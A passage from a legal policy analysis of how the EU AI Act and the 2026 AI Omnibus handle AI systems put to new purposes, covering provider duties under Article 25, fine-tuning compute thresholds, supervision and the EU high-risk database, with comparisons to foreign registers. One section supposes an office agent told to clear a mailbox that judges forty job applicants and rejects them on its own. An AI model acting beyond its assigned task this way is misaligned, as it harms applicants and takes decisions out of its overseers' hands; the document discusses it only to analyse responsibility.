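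Replacing the underlying model raises another problem. Because the grade must stay the same, a model that raised it would make the tool a new system, just as one that lowered it would. Ferrario's practical advice is less strict and is to reassess the system when its trustworthiness degrades.

A single grade also fits the Act poorly because the Act's requirements apply separately. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary decline in one measure if the others remain high, as in an overall safety rating for cars. But if new scoring weights make the recruitment tool unfair to older applicants, its compliance is affected even if its accuracy improves enough to keep the overall grade. Providers would also choose the grade's measures and weights themselves, which Ferrario accepts as long as they declare and justify their choices. Ferrario presents the criteria as an aid to auditing and has not tested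 them as a compliance procedure.

The approach is weakest for general-purpose systems. A chat assistant's technical function is to generate text from prompts, whether it summarises letters, acts as a virtual therapist or ranks job applicants. Ferrario concedes that fixing the technical function is necessary but not sufficient, and recommends that providers also document practical uses and social roles. Repurposing would then appear as a change in the documented use, but only if the original documents were specific enough.

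### Systems already on the market

High-risk systems that reach the market before the new rules start will have no initial assessment under the Act against which to compare later changes. Article 111(2), which the AI Omnibus rewrote, exempts them until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". According to the Omnibus preamble, the exemption covers a type and model of system, so the date that matters is when the first unit went on sale or into use. If a vendor lawfully sold one copy of a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the tool without an assessment while the design remains unchanged, even to a retailer that first buys it in 2029.

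Suppose this retailer then starts using the tool for promotions without altering it. Article 111(2) and the Omnibus preamble refer only to changes in design. Article 3(23) names a change of purpose as a separate ground, which suggests that legislators would have included purpose in Article 111(2) if they had wanted it to count. On this reading, the new use would not count as a change under Article 111(2).

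The main argument against that reading is Recital 177 of the original Act, which treats significant changes in design or intended purpose as equivalent in substance to substantial modifications. The Omnibus did not remove this recital. A court could rely on it to end the exemption when the purpose changes, particularly since the exemption was meant to avoid disrupting existing uses. The wording of the article still favours the retailer, but the question will probably stay open until the Commission or a court addresses it.

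The exemption is harder to claim for a system that was not high-risk before. If a company in 2029 turns an ordinary office assistant into a tool for ranking job candidates, no high-risk version of it was on the market before the start date, so the exemption arguably does not apply.

The exemption has no end date for private companies, so vendors have a reason to avoid significant redesigns, including ones that would make a tool fairer. This incentive may be weaker for online products, which vendors update often, but the vendor will usually be the first to judge whether an update is significant.

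For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A council that buys a tool in 2026 to recommend housing-benefit decisions could use it without an assessment until then. Because the deadline depends on the intended use, how it applies is less certain if a council adopts a tool that the vendor designed only for private landlords.

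## Who answers for the new purpose

A customer can put an AI system to a new use without asking the company that made it. Article 25 of the AI Act determines when that customer takes over the provider's legal duties. For the listed high-risk uses, the article applies only from 2 December 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, gives three ways for a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party to become the provider of a high-risk system:

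- Under point (a), it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- Under point (b), it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- Under point (c), it changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, which may be a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Under point (a), a recruitment agency that buys a CV-screening tool and offers it to clients under its own brand becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else. The agency and the original vendor may agree by contract that the vendor keeps the provider's duties. Points (b) and (c) do not allow this, so in those cases a contract could probably settle only which company bears the cost.

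Point (b) depends on whether the system has been substantially modified, meaning that an unplanned change affects its compliance or changes the purpose it was assessed for. The retailer that adds video analysis to its applicant-ranking tool would probably become the tool's provider under this point.

Point (c) matters most for general-purpose systems. In CERRE's clearest example, a company licenses a chat assistant and builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a new purpose. This holds whatever technique the company used, even if, as here, it has not altered the assistant or the model underneath.

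### Whether a customer can change the intended purpose

Point (c) is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is based only on the provider's own documents and statements. Under a strict reading, a customer could never modify the intended purpose just by using a system differently, because that does not change what the provider has written or said. Point (c) would then mostly apply to companies that resell a system for a new use.

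That reading is probably too narrow, because Article 25 expressly names deployers. It makes more sense to treat a customer that adopts a new purpose as the provider for that purpose, so that the customer's instructions and decisions show the system's current purpose.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) goes further, arguing that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose by choosing the specific use. It concludes that a user who chooses a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties. This reading fits point (c) but conflicts with the Commission's draft guidelines, which treat an assistant marketed without consistent limits as high-risk from release. Under the guidelines, point (c) would not apply, because it covers only systems not classified as high-risk, and the user would remain an ordinary deployer.

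The two views therefore put the main burden on different companies. The Commission's view is closer to the definition, which refers to the use intended "by the provider". DLA Piper's view is easier to defend where the vendor has clearly excluded high-risk uses, and in those cases both views lead to the same result.

The word "classified" could refer to a system's legal status or to the vendor's own conclusion about it. If it means the vendor's conclusion, a vendor that wrongly decided its assistant was not high-risk could argue that the first customer to use it for hiring had taken over the vendor's duties. The legal-status reading is better because the other would let a vendor benefit from its own mistake. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with detailed examples of all three routes.

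Article 26(1) requires deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. An employer that uses an unmodified entry-level hiring tool to choose managers, against the instructions, would breach this duty. It might also become the provider under Article 25(1)(b), but the Act does not settle whether a new use without a technical change can be a substantial modification.

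Article 26(1) applies only to high-risk systems. Someone who ignores an ordinary assistant's usage policy may be breaking a contract, but the Act's high-risk rules don't apply unless the new use is itself high-risk.

### What the new provider must do

A customer that becomes a provider takes on the full set of duties in Article 16, which is available in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the July changes marked. The new provider must:

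- ensure that the system meets the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system and keep the documentation, as well as any logs under its control;
- put its name and contact details on the system or its documents;
- complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking, the label that shows compliance with EU product rules;
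- register itself and the system where the Act requires this;
- correct, withdraw or disable the system if it does not comply, and demonstrate compliance to an authority on request;
- meet EU accessibility rules.

Other articles also require monitoring after release and reporting of serious incidents. Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler documentation and quality management, but the Act has no lighter rules for a customer that became a provider by accident.

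The provider must complete the conformity assessment before putting the system into service, which includes its own first use of the system. A company whose staff gradually start using an assistant for a high-risk purpose will usually have missed this deadline by the time anyone notices. It would then have to stop that use, either permanently or until it completed the assessment.

### What the original provider still owes

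Once a customer becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the original company is no longer the provider of that specific system, though it remains the provider for its other customers. Under Article 25(2), it must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other help needed to comply with the Act.

The European Union made this duty more specific in the AI Omnibus. Where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing and validation. The article also protects trade secrets and intellectual property, so the two providers may still disagree about how much the original provider must disclose.

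The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors therefore have good reason to add such a prohibition. General-purpose vendors have another reason, because under the Commission's draft guidelines an assistant avoids high-risk status if its materials consistently exclude high-risk uses. The same exclusion will usually release the vendor from the duty to cooperate. If the materials exclude nothing, the draft usually treats the assistant as high-risk already, so point (c) does not apply.

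As a result, a customer who repurposes a general assistant will seldom be entitled to the vendor's help under Article 25(2). The duty to help is more useful for narrower products. Suppose a vendor sells software for sorting office documents, describes only that use and prohibits no others. If a university adapts the software to rank applicants for admission, the university becomes the provider, and the vendor must help it.

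CERRE finds several details of the release unclear, because the Act does not specify where the prohibition must appear or whether the vendor must support it with technical safeguards. A filter that blocks hiring questions costs more than a line in a contract and may also block harmless questions. The text refers only to a clear specification, which suggests that a written prohibition is enough, although guidelines could call for more.

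Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component used in it to agree in writing on the information, access and assistance the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

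This paragraph does not release suppliers that prohibit high-risk use, and CERRE considers it unclear whether they must still cooperate under it. If they must, the release in Article 25(2) achieves little, because the customer could ask for much the same help as a component buyer. But legislators rewrote both paragraphs in July 2026 and put the release in only one of them. A court might distinguish between a company that integrates a component with the supplier's knowledge and one that ignores a prohibition, but the text does not make this distinction.

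The supplier may not know that an agreement is needed. CERRE finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider that it has modified the system. Developers of open-weight models may never learn who has built a hiring tool with them, since anyone can download the models, yet the paragraph appears to require a written agreement with each such company.

The Omnibus made breaches of both paragraphs punishable under Article 99(4), which already covered breaches of the provider duties in Article 16. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is whichever is lower. A vendor that refuses to cooperate risks a fine if it was required to cooperate.

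### Staff who improvise

The recruiting tool in CERRE's example is relatively easy to judge because someone designed it for recruiting. An office assistant is harder to judge when personnel staff begin using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. CERRE finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider. It warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

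One way to judge the tasks is by how the law would treat a product sold for each. A tool that only summarises CVs might qualify for the exemption for preparatory work, as long as it does not profile candidates. A tool that compares candidates would probably be high-risk, because evaluating candidates is a listed use. The European Commission denies the exemption to a system whose recommendations directly affect which jobseekers are referred to employers. Comparisons that shape a shortlist have a similar effect, even if a recruiter writes the final list.

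It is harder to say when the company, and not just one recruiter, has changed the purpose. If managers circulate a prompt for comparing candidates or train staff to use one, the company has made a decision, and point (c) fits well. If a single recruiter tries such a prompt once, requiring the company to run a quality management system and add a CE marking seems excessive.

If only written decisions counted, a company could avoid the duties by writing nothing down. Counting every use, however, could make a company a provider even if it had banned the practice. A sensible test for cases in between would be whether managers knew, or should have known, about regular use and let it continue, but neither the Act nor the draft guidelines adopts such a test.

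The same test could help with CERRE's university example, where teachers use an assistant to write sample solutions and then grade by hand. This looks further from high-risk use because the assistant never sees students' answers. Some connection remains, though, since an error in a sample solution could lower students' marks.

### Agents that enter a high-risk area on their own

Point (c) assumes that someone changes the purpose. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to clear a backlog in a shared mailbox that contains forty job applications. The agent judges which applicants are qualified and sends rejections to the rest. This work would be high-risk in a purpose-built product, but nobody chose to use the agent for recruitment.

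CERRE considers point (c) poorly suited to systems whose real purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The Commission's draft does not solve the problem, because its rule on linked actions covers only actions that serve an *intended* high-risk purpose.

There are reasons to hold either company responsible. The vendor added the planning and tool use that made the refusals possible, and it may have advertised the agent for any office task. If so, the draft might treat the agent as high-risk from release, which would make the vendor responsible. The customer gave the agent its goal and access to the mailbox, and was best placed to know that the mailbox contained applications.

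The wording of the goal may also matter. Telling an agent to deal with the job applications comes close to deciding to use it for recruitment, while telling it to tidy a mailbox does not. On a narrow reading, nobody would become the provider in the second case, although other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, would still apply.

One workable approach would be to apply point (c) once a customer finds the refusals and lets the agent continue, because the customer has then accepted the new purpose. This would do nothing for the first forty applicants, and it would give customers a reason not to look closely at what their agents do. CERRE asks the Commission to explain how responsibility is divided between the provider of an agent and the organisation in whose systems it acts.

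### Modified models and the compute threshold

A company may fine-tune a general-purpose model, meaning train it further on new data, or just write better prompts for it. This choice matters under a separate set of rules for models. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act does not address who is responsible when someone modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission addressed this in guidelines in July 2025.

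As the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its duties are then limited to the modification. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

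Many companies cannot find out or estimate that figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, another law firm's summary, gives the fallback thresholds. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes a model has the most advanced capabilities. For other models, it is one third of 10^23 FLOP, the level the guidelines use to identify a general-purpose model.

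Take a bank that fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 50,000 old job applications. Each application has about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of text, and the training goes through the whole set three times. That makes 300 million tokens. A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The bank therefore uses about 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. How far this falls short of the threshold depends on which figure applies:

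| What the bank knows about the original model | Threshold in FLOP | Threshold compared with the bank's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 | about 56,000 times larger |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 19,000 times larger |
| Compute unknown, model has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 185 times larger |

The bank has adapted the model to judge job applicants, but its training compute is still far below even the lowest threshold. With prompts alone, the bank would use no training compute, because the computing power needed to answer a prompt counts as use of the model, not training. The underlying test gives the same result, because a new purpose does not change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change of purpose alone therefore cannot make a customer the provider of a general-purpose model.

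A company gains very little by choosing prompts to stay below the threshold, since ordinary fine-tuning would not reach it either. Prompting also doesn't help under Article 25(1)(c), which depends on the system's purpose. If the bank builds a tool to rank applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system whether it fine-tunes or prompts.

The choice of technique can still affect whether anyone discovers the new use. Fine-tuning leaves a dataset, a model file and usually an invoice, but a prompt that recruiters paste into a chat window may leave only the chats. A company that wants to avoid the high-risk rules therefore has a reason to prefer informal prompting, which makes it harder to prove that the company decided to change the purpose.

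CERRE notes another exception in the Act's preamble, under which the model rules generally do not cover a company's own model used only for internal processes. The exception does not apply if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, if they affect people's rights, or if the model has systemic risk. A hiring or benefits system would probably affect people's rights and so fall outside the exception, but the company would first have to modify the model enough to become a model provider.

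### Which authority supervises whom

The AI Office's exclusive supervision of systems that share a developer with their underlying model comes from the new Article 75(1). The European Union made four exceptions:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws that the Act lists;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities or financial institutions, where these have their own designated supervisors;
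- systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Office also supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, whoever made the model. It can inspect premises and order a company to explain its system or keep data. It can also impose fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that does not comply with its orders. It may act on a complaint before opening a formal investigation.

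Customers outside the vendor's group normally remain under their national authority, but it is less certain who supervises a customer that becomes a provider. The new article covers deployers that "are also the provider", and the assistant still comes from the company that made the model, so a literal reading could bring the customer under the AI Office. However, the preamble leaves outside deployers to national authorities, which suggests that the customer would stay under national supervision. That also seems more natural, because the new provider did not develop the model.

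Whether the vendor or the customer answers for a hiring use may depend on how the vendor advertised its assistant. The AI Office would judge the advertising and a national authority would judge the customer's conduct, which makes disputes about responsibility harder to resolve. The two could disagree about whether the vendor clearly excluded hiring uses. Both companies could count as providers if only the national authority considered the exclusion clear, and neither might if only the AI Office did.

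### The council that becomes a provider

In the housing-benefit example, responsibility depends on the product and on which uses its vendor excluded. Suppose the council has a general assistant whose materials all clearly exclude decisions about benefits. If managers let staff use it to judge who qualifies, point (c) makes the council the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(2) does not require the vendor to help the council. If the vendor made both the model and the assistant, the AI Office would supervise the vendor for the product it sells.

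The council could test the assistant's accuracy on claims that officials have already decided. Documenting how the vendor trained the model, and on what data, would be much harder. The assistant would also keep changing after the assessment if the vendor hosts it. The council would have to judge whether each new model was a substantial modification, though it might not know that the model had been replaced. For most councils, the realistic options are to stop using the assistant for this purpose or buy a tool that a vendor has assessed for housing benefits.

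If the vendor's materials set no consistent limits, the vendor would be responsible under the Commission's draft. The council would then be a deployer with a duty to follow the instructions, which might not cover benefits. Under DLA Piper's approach, the council would still be responsible. Until the Commission or a court settles this, a cautious council would assume it might be the provider.

The cooperation duty is most useful when the council has a dedicated tool that only summarises claim files, and the vendor has documented why the tool is exempt from high-risk status. If staff adapt the tool to recommend who qualifies, the council becomes the provider. The vendor must then share its documentation, explain known failures and allow testing, unless it has prohibited high-risk use.

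The council might also become the provider if officials stop opening the files, which removes the reason for the exemption. The officials' review was a condition of use, so the council has arguably changed the tool's purpose by dropping that review. The opposing argument is that the tool still does exactly what the vendor said it would do.

As both provider and deployer, the council would register the system and its own use of it. Before using the system, the council would have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and the Omnibus allows it to refer to its data protection assessment where the two overlap. The use would stay high-risk if the council outsourced it, because the European Commission reads the listed public-sector uses as covering private companies that do the work for an authority. If a contractor adopted the assistant to judge claims, the contractor might become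 the provider instead.

The council may face weaker penalties than a private company would. Under Article 99(8), each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so in some countries the council might have to stop using the assistant but pay no fine.

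## What the EU database records and when an entry must change

In the housing-benefit example, the council that becomes a provider has to record the new use in the EU database, but it cannot do so yet because the database is not running. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported for the news site Euractiv that the Commission would not open it until the second half of 2027. *The View from Brussels # 27-2026* (2026), a newsletter from the internet industry association eco, puts the opening in the third quarter, citing Euractiv.

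For now the Commission has a test version online. Its home page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes the site as the official database but carries the label POC, presumably for "proof of concept". The contents look like trial data. For example, the *Providers* page lists a company called High Risk Test CY and gives Google's home page as another company's website.

The delay may have little effect on new systems, although the registration duty formally began in August 2026. If the Council is right that no listed system counts as high-risk before December 2027, a database that opens in the third quarter of that year will be ready in time, with only a few months to spare.

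The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market covers the whole Act, including registration, so older systems will be missing from the database for longer. A benefits tool that a council buys in 2026 might have no entry until August 2030 if its design stays the same, and a hiring tool sold only to private employers might never have one.

### Who registers, and where

Article 49 ties registration to release for providers (*Article 49 Registration*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy) and to first use for public authorities. The authorities' duty also covers EU institutions and anyone acting on behalf of a public body, which should include a contractor that decides benefit claims for a council.

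Under Article 26(8), a public authority that finds no entry for a high-risk system it plans to use must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. This check should work well when an authority buys a product sold for a listed use, but it does nothing when staff gradually turn an ordinary assistant into a high-risk system, because nobody then has a reason to look for an entry.

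Several groups of systems are missing from the public part of the database:

- **Policing, migration, asylum and border control.** Providers and authorities register these systems in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The entries are also shorter. The provider leaves out the system's inputs, operating logic and instructions, and the authority leaves out its impact assessments.
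- **Critical infrastructure.** Providers register these systems nationally. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the test site lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, and refers providers to their national authorities. Article 49 does not specify what a national entry must contain or whether the public can read it.
- **Most regulated products.** The preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 131*, leaves out systems related to products that existing EU product law covers. An AI component in a lift therefore has no entry. The position is less clear for a medical device that sorts emergency patients, because emergency triage is also a listed use and Article 49 has no exception for products.
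- **Tests in real-world conditions.** According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see these, unless the provider agrees to publish them.

If a police force adopts a tool that councils already use, the force's registration goes into the closed section, and the public entry for the tool may stay the same.

### What each entry contains

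The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, divides the information into three sections. Section A is for providers of high-risk systems, section B is for providers that claim the exemption, and section C is for deployers that are public authorities.

| Information | High-risk provider (A) | Exempted provider (B) | Public deployer (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
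| Name and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identity of the system | Trade name and a traceable reference | Trade name and a traceable reference | Link to the provider's entry |
| Intended purpose | Yes, with the components and functions the system supports | Yes | No |
| Inputs and operating logic | Brief description | No | No |
| Ground for exemption | Not applicable | The Article 6(3) condition only | Not applicable |
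| Status, such as on the market or recalled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Countries where it is available | Yes | No | No |
| Proof of compliance | Declaration of conformity, and an outside body's certificate where there is one | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes, except in policing and migration | No | No |
| Impact assessments | No | No | Summaries |

The field for the intended purpose matters most for repurposing, because outsiders can compare it with what they observe. However, the provider writes it, and Annex VIII does not specify how much detail it needs. "Supports recruitment decisions" would fit both a tool for ranking shop assistants and a tool for choosing directors. A reader of a section A entry can turn to the instructions for use, which should be more precise, but a section B entry does not include them.

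An entry has no field for a version number or for the general-purpose model underneath the system. A vendor could replace the model in its recruitment tool and leave every description in its entry unchanged, since the purpose, the inputs and probably the summary of the operating logic would be the same. The entry would have to change only if the replacement was a substantial modification, because the vendor would then need a new declaration of conformity. An authority that discovered a fault in a model would also find it hard to identify every registered tool built on it.

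### Where the deployer's use appears

Article 49(3) requires a public authority to register its use of a system, but section C has no field for describing that use. The authority gives its name, the name of the person submitting the information, and a link to the provider's entry. That entry contains the provider's description of what the system is for, which may differ from what the authority does with it.

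The test site has the same limitation. The European Commission's *Deployments* page lists each system with its deployer, area, status and a date. Six of these systems also appear on the first page of the Commission's *High-risk AI systems* list with the same area and status, so the site apparently copies both from the provider's entry. One trial row lists the police in The Hague as the deployer of a product called VisionAI 3000, under "Education and Vocational Training". If that entry were real, readers couldn't tell from the list whether the police were using the product to train recruits or for something else. The Commission may still change the layout before it opens the database.

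The actual use can therefore appear only through the remaining two fields, which hold summaries of impact assessments. The first is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Public bodies must carry one out before they first use a listed high-risk system, except for critical infrastructure. So must private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The assessment describes:

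- the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific risks to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise.

The fundamental rights impact assessment would be a good record of use if the public could read it. The deployer sends its results to the market surveillance authority, but the database entry must include only "a summary of the findings". A council could summarise the risks it found and hardly mention the process in which it uses the system. The assessment requirement is also worded for a deployer that keeps to the intended purpose, so a council that has moved away from that purpose has no obvious place to say so.

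The second summary is of the data protection impact assessment, where data protection law requires one. That assessment must describe the purposes for which an organisation processes personal data, so its summary may be the better place to look for the system's actual use. But Annex VIII does not specify what this summary must include either.

The AI Office could improve this without new legislation. The Omnibus requires it to develop a template questionnaire for the Article 27 assessment. If the template began with a plain description of the use and the Commission asked authorities to copy it into their summary, the database would show much more of what deployers do. The AI Office is not required to design it that way. Private companies would be unaffected, because a bank that scores borrowers must carry out the assessment but has no duty to register.

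### Keeping an entry up to date

All three sections of Annex VIII require the information to be "kept up to date". The provider, or the authorised representative acting in the EU for a provider based elsewhere, must do this for sections A and B, and the public authority must do it for section C. Neither has to correct the other's entries, and Article 71 does not require the Commission to check them.

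Annex VIII sets no deadline for updates, whereas a provider normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. Without a deadline, an authority can object to a plainly wrong entry but will struggle to prove that an update came too late. The Omnibus strengthened enforcement for some companies by letting the AI Office fine those it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. For other companies, the penalty for an outdated entry may depend on national rules.

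The duty to update covers only the information in the database fields. A vendor that starts advertising its entry-level hiring tool for promotion decisions has changed the intended purpose, so it must update the entry. This change would probably also be a substantial modification, which makes the tool a new system in law and suggests that the vendor must register again before release. The Act does not specify whether the vendor should then create a second entry or overwrite the first. If the vendor planned the change in its first assessment, it does not need to register again, and it must update the entry only if one of the descriptions no longer fits.

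Under Article 27(2), a deployer must update its assessment if it considers that one of the listed elements has changed. To update its database entry, the council would have to notice that its process was different, decide that the difference mattered, revise the assessment, and then revise the summary. The first two steps are the most likely to fail, because a manager who doesn't think of a new habit as a new use won't start the update. The council may also rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, which makes it easier to treat a somewhat different use as covered.

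Neither Annex VIII nor Article 71 requires the Commission to keep old versions of an entry visible. If a vendor changes its description from "ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs" to "ranks applicants for retail jobs", later visitors may see only the second description, with no sign that the tool's purpose has grown. The status field includes systems that are no longer on the market, so legislators seem to have expected entries to remain after the products are withdrawn, but that doesn't mean the database keeps a history of what each entry contained.

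The Commission could add a version history, because it sets the database's functional specifications in consultation with experts. Until it does, outsiders would have to make their own. Under Article 71, the public information should be machine-readable, so a researcher could download the entries every month and compare them. This would reveal only the changes that providers and authorities had entered.

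### The dispute over exempted systems

The European Commission's AI Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have ended registration for systems that providers had exempted under Article 6(3), though providers would still have had to write down their assessments. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could become an enforcement loophole.

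They had a reasonable case. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and registration is how an authority learns that a company has made this decision. Without it, the authority could still demand the written assessment, but would first have to find out that the system existed. FRA (2025), the EU's fundamental rights agency, had already concluded from interviews with people who work with high-risk AI that a broad reading of the exemption could create loopholes. It pointed out that even systems for simple tasks such as handling files can affect people's rights if their results are inaccurate.

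Parliament and the Council restored the duty in their provisional deal of May 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, a law firm's summary, says the deal reversed earlier drafts but reduced the information required. The final text shortens the entry by deleting two points from section B. Point 7 was a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9 listed the countries where the system was available.

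According to the Omnibus preamble, the deletions are more proportionate because exempted systems do not pose a significant risk, providers must still document their reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it. The preamble also describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's original plan to abolish it.

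The argument is stronger for the list of countries than for the summary of reasons. A vendor that sells online would have had to edit its entry each time it entered a new market, for a product that is supposed to be low-risk. The summary would have taken little extra work, because the provider has to write the full assessment anyway. Many companies, though, would probably have filled the field with standard phrases.

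Still, the public loses useful information. A citizen can now read that a tool performs "a narrow procedural task" but not why the provider thinks so. If the reason was that officials always read the full file, a claimant or journalist who knew they had stopped could have used a published summary to challenge the exemption. The intended purpose field might mention this condition, but it doesn't have to. Without the list of countries, people also cannot tell whether an exempted tool is on sale where they live. Authorities lose less because they can request the full assessment once the entry alerts them to the system.

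### The housing-benefit assistant in the database

The information a citizen could find about the council depends on which product the council started with. The cases below assume that the database is running and that the rules for listed systems apply.

In the first case, the general assistant's materials clearly exclude decisions about benefits. While council staff use it to summarise letters, neither the vendor nor the council has an entry. Before managers let staff use it to judge claims, the council must make two entries. As provider, it must describe the new purpose and upload a declaration of conformity, which it can sign only after completing the conformity assessment. As deployer, it must link to that entry and summarise its impact assessments. Citizens could then read the purpose, the instructions and the main risks the council had identified.

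If the council doesn't realise it has become a provider, a search of the database for the council's name finds nothing, as it did when staff were summarising letters. The vendor has no entry to correct, because the purpose it gave its product hasn't changed.

If the vendor's materials set no consistent limits on use, the assistant is high-risk from release under the Commission's draft reading. The vendor should then register it, and the council should register as a deployer even if it only uses the assistant to summarise letters. When staff later start using it to judge claims, no new entry is due because the vendor's description already covers that use. Only the summaries in the council's entry might change.

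The vendor of a dedicated tool that summarises claim files makes a section B entry for it. The council makes no entry because deployers register only high-risk systems, so a citizen can find the product in the database but not learn there that the council uses it. If staff adapt the tool to recommend who qualifies, the council must make the same two entries as in the first case. The vendor's entry doesn't change, so the database could list much the same software as exempt under the vendor's name and high-risk under the council's. Annex VIII does not require the vendor's and council's entries to be linked, although the council might mention the original product when it identifies its own.

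The database works best when the vendor sells a tool to recommend who qualifies. The vendor and the council both register from the start, and a citizen can see the purpose, the instructions and the council's summaries. If the council then lets the recommendations take effect automatically, it should update its Article 27 assessment, because that assessment covers human oversight, and also the published summary if the findings change. The vendor's entry would probably still describe a tool that advises officials. A citizen who first looked at the database after the update might notice the inconsistency, but without a version history could not tell when officials had stopped making the decisions.

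## How other public registers handle change

In the EU database, a public authority links to the vendor's entry but has no field for describing how it uses the system. China, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands publish details of algorithms in use through registers designed differently from the EU's. Some of these registers have run for years, and each handles a change of purpose in its own way.

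### Registering a system and registering a use

A register can hold one entry for each system or one for each use. If a benefits agency licenses a general assistant to summarise letters and translate leaflets, the assistant has one entry in a register of systems and two in a register of uses. If staff then start using it to judge claims, its description in the register of systems is out of date, and the register of uses is missing an entry.

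Registering uses suits repurposing better, at least in principle. A new purpose creates a duty to register even if the software is unchanged, so nobody has to decide whether a modification was substantial or which company is now the provider. The duty also falls on the agency, which usually knows more about its own uses than the vendor does.

One weakness is that citizens can't easily spot a missing entry. They can compare an outdated description with what the agency does, but they have nothing to compare if nobody wrote an entry. Auditors can find missing entries more easily because they can check the register against contracts and ask staff what they use.

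Registering uses also requires a rule for where one use ends and the next begins. "Fraud detection" could be registered once for a whole agency or separately for each benefit. An agency that describes its uses broadly will seldom have to add an entry, much as a vendor with a broadly worded intended purpose will seldom need a new assessment.

Of the five registers, only the US inventories are lists of AI uses. The others list algorithms, tools or systems, although most also include a question about what each one is for.

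| | China | Canada | United States | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit registered | An algorithm in a provider's online service | An automated decision system | A use case | An algorithmic tool that influences decisions | One algorithm in one organisation |
| Is purpose a field? | Yes, as "domain of application" | Within the impact assessment | Yes, as the problem the AI should solve | Yes, in the description | Yes, as the purpose of development |
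| What forces an update | Any change in the filed information | A change in functionality or scope, or a scheduled review | The annual inventory | Left to guidance | No legal duty |
| Deadline | 10 working days | None fixed | A date the White House sets each year | Left to guidance | None |
| Sanction | Warning, then suspension and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan | No fine | None in the reporting guidance | No statutory penalty | None |
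| Past versions public | Not required | Not required | Some agencies keep earlier years online | Optional list of update dates | Standard has an edit-history section |

### China's ten working days

China has the most precise update rule. Its rules, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, have applied since March 2022 to online services that use algorithms to provide information. Only providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file. Within 10 working days of starting such a service, the provider must file its name, the form of service, the domain of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the information it intends to publish.

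If the filed information changes, the provider has 10 working days to amend the filing. If it ends the service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing. Regulators publish each complete filing and issue a number, which the provider must display on its website or app.

The filing includes the algorithm's domain of application, so a provider may have to report a new purpose even if the algorithm stays the same. A video platform that files an algorithm for ranking entertainment clips and later uses it to rank job advertisements has probably changed the domain. Switching from comedy clips to cooking clips probably would not change it, unless the platform had described the domain very narrowly.

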